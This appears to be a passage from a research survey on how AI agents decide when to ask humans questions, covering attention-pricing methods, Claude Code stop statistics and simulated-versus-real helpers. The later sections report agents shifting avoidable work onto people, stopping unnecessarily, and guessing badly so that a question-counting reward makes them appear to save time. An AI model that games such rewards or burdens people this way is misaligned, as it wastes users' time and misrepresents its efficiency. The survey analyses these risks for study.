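If only agents A and B are waiting, she should answer A first, because B loses little by waiting. If C is waiting too, she should answer B first, even though nothing about A or B has changed. If she answers A first, B's search will probably fail and B will still need her, so C has to wait behind B. If she answers B while A searches, A will probably find its own answer, which leaves her free for C. A score calculated for each agent separately therefore can't give the right order in both cases.

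#### Pricing pairs of tasks

An exact solution has to consider every combination of the tasks' situations, and their number grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues instead solve each task alone and each pair of tasks exactly. For tasks i and j, the price of sharing the manager is

price(i, j) = cost of both when they share her − cost of i alone − cost of j alone.

Suppose the person answering questions is available half the time, and two agents that can only wait for her have delay costs of 4 and 1 per period. She should answer the more urgent one first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, which adds an extra cost of 2 for the pair. The method estimates the cost of a group of tasks by adding the cost of each task on its own to the extra cost of every pair. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated later cost.

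Wang and colleagues tested this on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, small enough to compute the best possible policy.

| Policy | Average cost above the best possible | Average saving with the pairwise method |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise method | 0.07% | |
| Same method without the prices | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |
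| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |

In small groups, nearly all of the saving over the three simple rules comes from planning each task well (second row). Accounting for the shared person adds very little there, but it matters more as the group grows. With 48 tasks, using prices saved 12.1% compared with the same method without them.

In a further test, GPT-6.1 Sol agents compared suppliers' quotes, read documents and chose suppliers, while a script played the manager. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, agents that ignored each other never searched and asked four questions per group of four tasks. Agents given the prices searched 3.6 times and asked three questions, because an agent that finds its own answer leaves the manager free to help the others. This saved 11.2% on average. The savings varied widely across only ten groups, but the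 average is easier to believe because the model predicted 9.4%.

All this rests on the strong assumptions that the manager's answers and the results of successful searches are always correct, and that agents never act on a guess. It also assumes that a single controller sees every agent's situation and knows how often the manager is available and how likely each search is to succeed. When the controller underestimated the manager's availability by 20 percentage points, the average cost rose to only 0.74% above the best possible, but the worst case rose to 10.3% above it.

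The model's least realistic assumption is about the person's schedule. In the model, whether she is available now does not affect whether she will be available in the next period. The long gaps in the TraceLab data suggest that people work with their agents for a while and then leave for hours. The model also limits her to one answer per period, but a real person might answer five questions in a row. Wang and colleagues note that agents would then need to have their questions ready when a session starts.

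### What deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. We would expect this pattern from an agent with some sense of its own uncertainty, but complex tasks also give an agent more occasions to ask. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

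A separate sample of 500,000 completed turns shows why Claude Code stopped, with Claude itself sorting the reasons:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of the training methods and benchmarks described so far concern gaps in the instructions, which account for only about one stop in eight here. Agents most commonly stop to ask the person to compare several approaches, which may take much longer than supplying a missing date.

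People also help agents without waiting for a question. New users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Yet experienced users also let it run without step-by-step approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in as they gain experience, though experienced users may also bring harder tasks. In 32% of interruptions, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction. In some of these cases, the agent probably should have asked first. Watching an agent closely enough to catch its mistakes also takes attention, which a penalty on questions doesn't count.

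These figures don't show whether the questions were worth asking, because nobody compared the same tasks with and without questions. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, its employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models and more practiced users could both have contributed.

### How far results with simulated helpers carry over

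A simulated helper replies immediately, no matter how many questions it has already answered, and has no other work. An agent trained with one can still learn which facts a task depends on, because a purchase goes wrong without the delivery limit whether the agent would have to ask a person or a simulator for it. That part of the training should carry over fairly well to working with people, as long as they know the answers.

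What the agent learns about timing is less likely to carry over to real people. If every reply in training arrives before the agent's next step, the agent has no reason to ask early, do other work while it waits, or have its questions ready before the manager goes home. It also learns that a tenth question is no more of a burden than the first. A real person may answer the first three carefully and then tell the agent to decide for itself. In Ask2Decide, people often rejected a plan without saying what was wrong with it.

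Trials in which real people answered a trained agent's questions are few and small. The agent that Yao and colleagues trained to write app rules was much less accurate with two students than with a simulated user. Jiang and colleagues' exploring robot kept its advantage over a fixed rule when real operators replaced the simulated ones, perhaps because data from real people had shaped the simulation. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether people tire of an agent's questions after weeks of use.

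### Shifting work onto the helper

An agent trained to ask for whatever is useful to itself may learn to pass its work to a person. Suppose a robot, like that of Nguyen and colleagues, receives a penalty of 0.01 for each move or request. It has to find out which of two rice cookers in a pantry five moves away is newer. Walking there would add 0.05 to its penalty, while asking the owner to go and look would add only 0.01, so the robot does better by asking, and the owner has to make the trip.

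Rewards for information make this worse if they don't account for the person's effort. InfoPO's information reward, for example, doesn't count the time the person spent replying. Claude Code may sometimes stop for test results it could get itself, since coding agents can often run tests, but other stops must involve devices or accounts that only the user could reach. No experiment so far has measured how much avoidable work trained agents shift onto people.

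The right penalty for asking discourages questions that bring little benefit. It can also stop the robot from sending its owner to the pantry, if the penalty depends on how long she spends. At 0.05 per minute, a three-minute trip would add a penalty of 0.15, and the robot would walk there itself. However, the agent would have to predict her time before asking, and a short question can take a long time to answer. If the penalty is a fixed amount per message, the agent can put five demanding questions into one message and incur it only once.

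Raising the penalty for asking questions will make the agent guess more. If a guess is wrong, the person has to notice the mistake, explain it and check the repair, which may take longer than answering the question would have. If the reward counts only questions, an agent that guesses badly can appear to save the person time, so training would need to penalize corrections too.

Even with a complete and accurate cost term, an agent can shift work onto the person who answers its questions, because it minimizes the total cost regardless of who bears it. In the example with one unit of other work, asking first lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the manager's share, for notifications and answers, from 1.00 to 1.75. The gain comes from finishing the purchase sooner, which may benefit her employer more than her. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor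 measure of how well an agent uses human attention, which is true if the aim is the lowest total cost. A manager who wants two uninterrupted hours for her contract needs a limit on when agents may interrupt her, regardless of how much their purchases would gain from asking.

Hochstein makes a related point from cognitive systems engineering, which studies how people work with automation. New automation seldom just reduces people's work, and often gives them a different kind of work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of Anthropic employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Employees also produced more, so the change may well have been worthwhile for the company. The share also includes building tools and monitoring agents, so it doesn't show how much of the new work came from answering questions.
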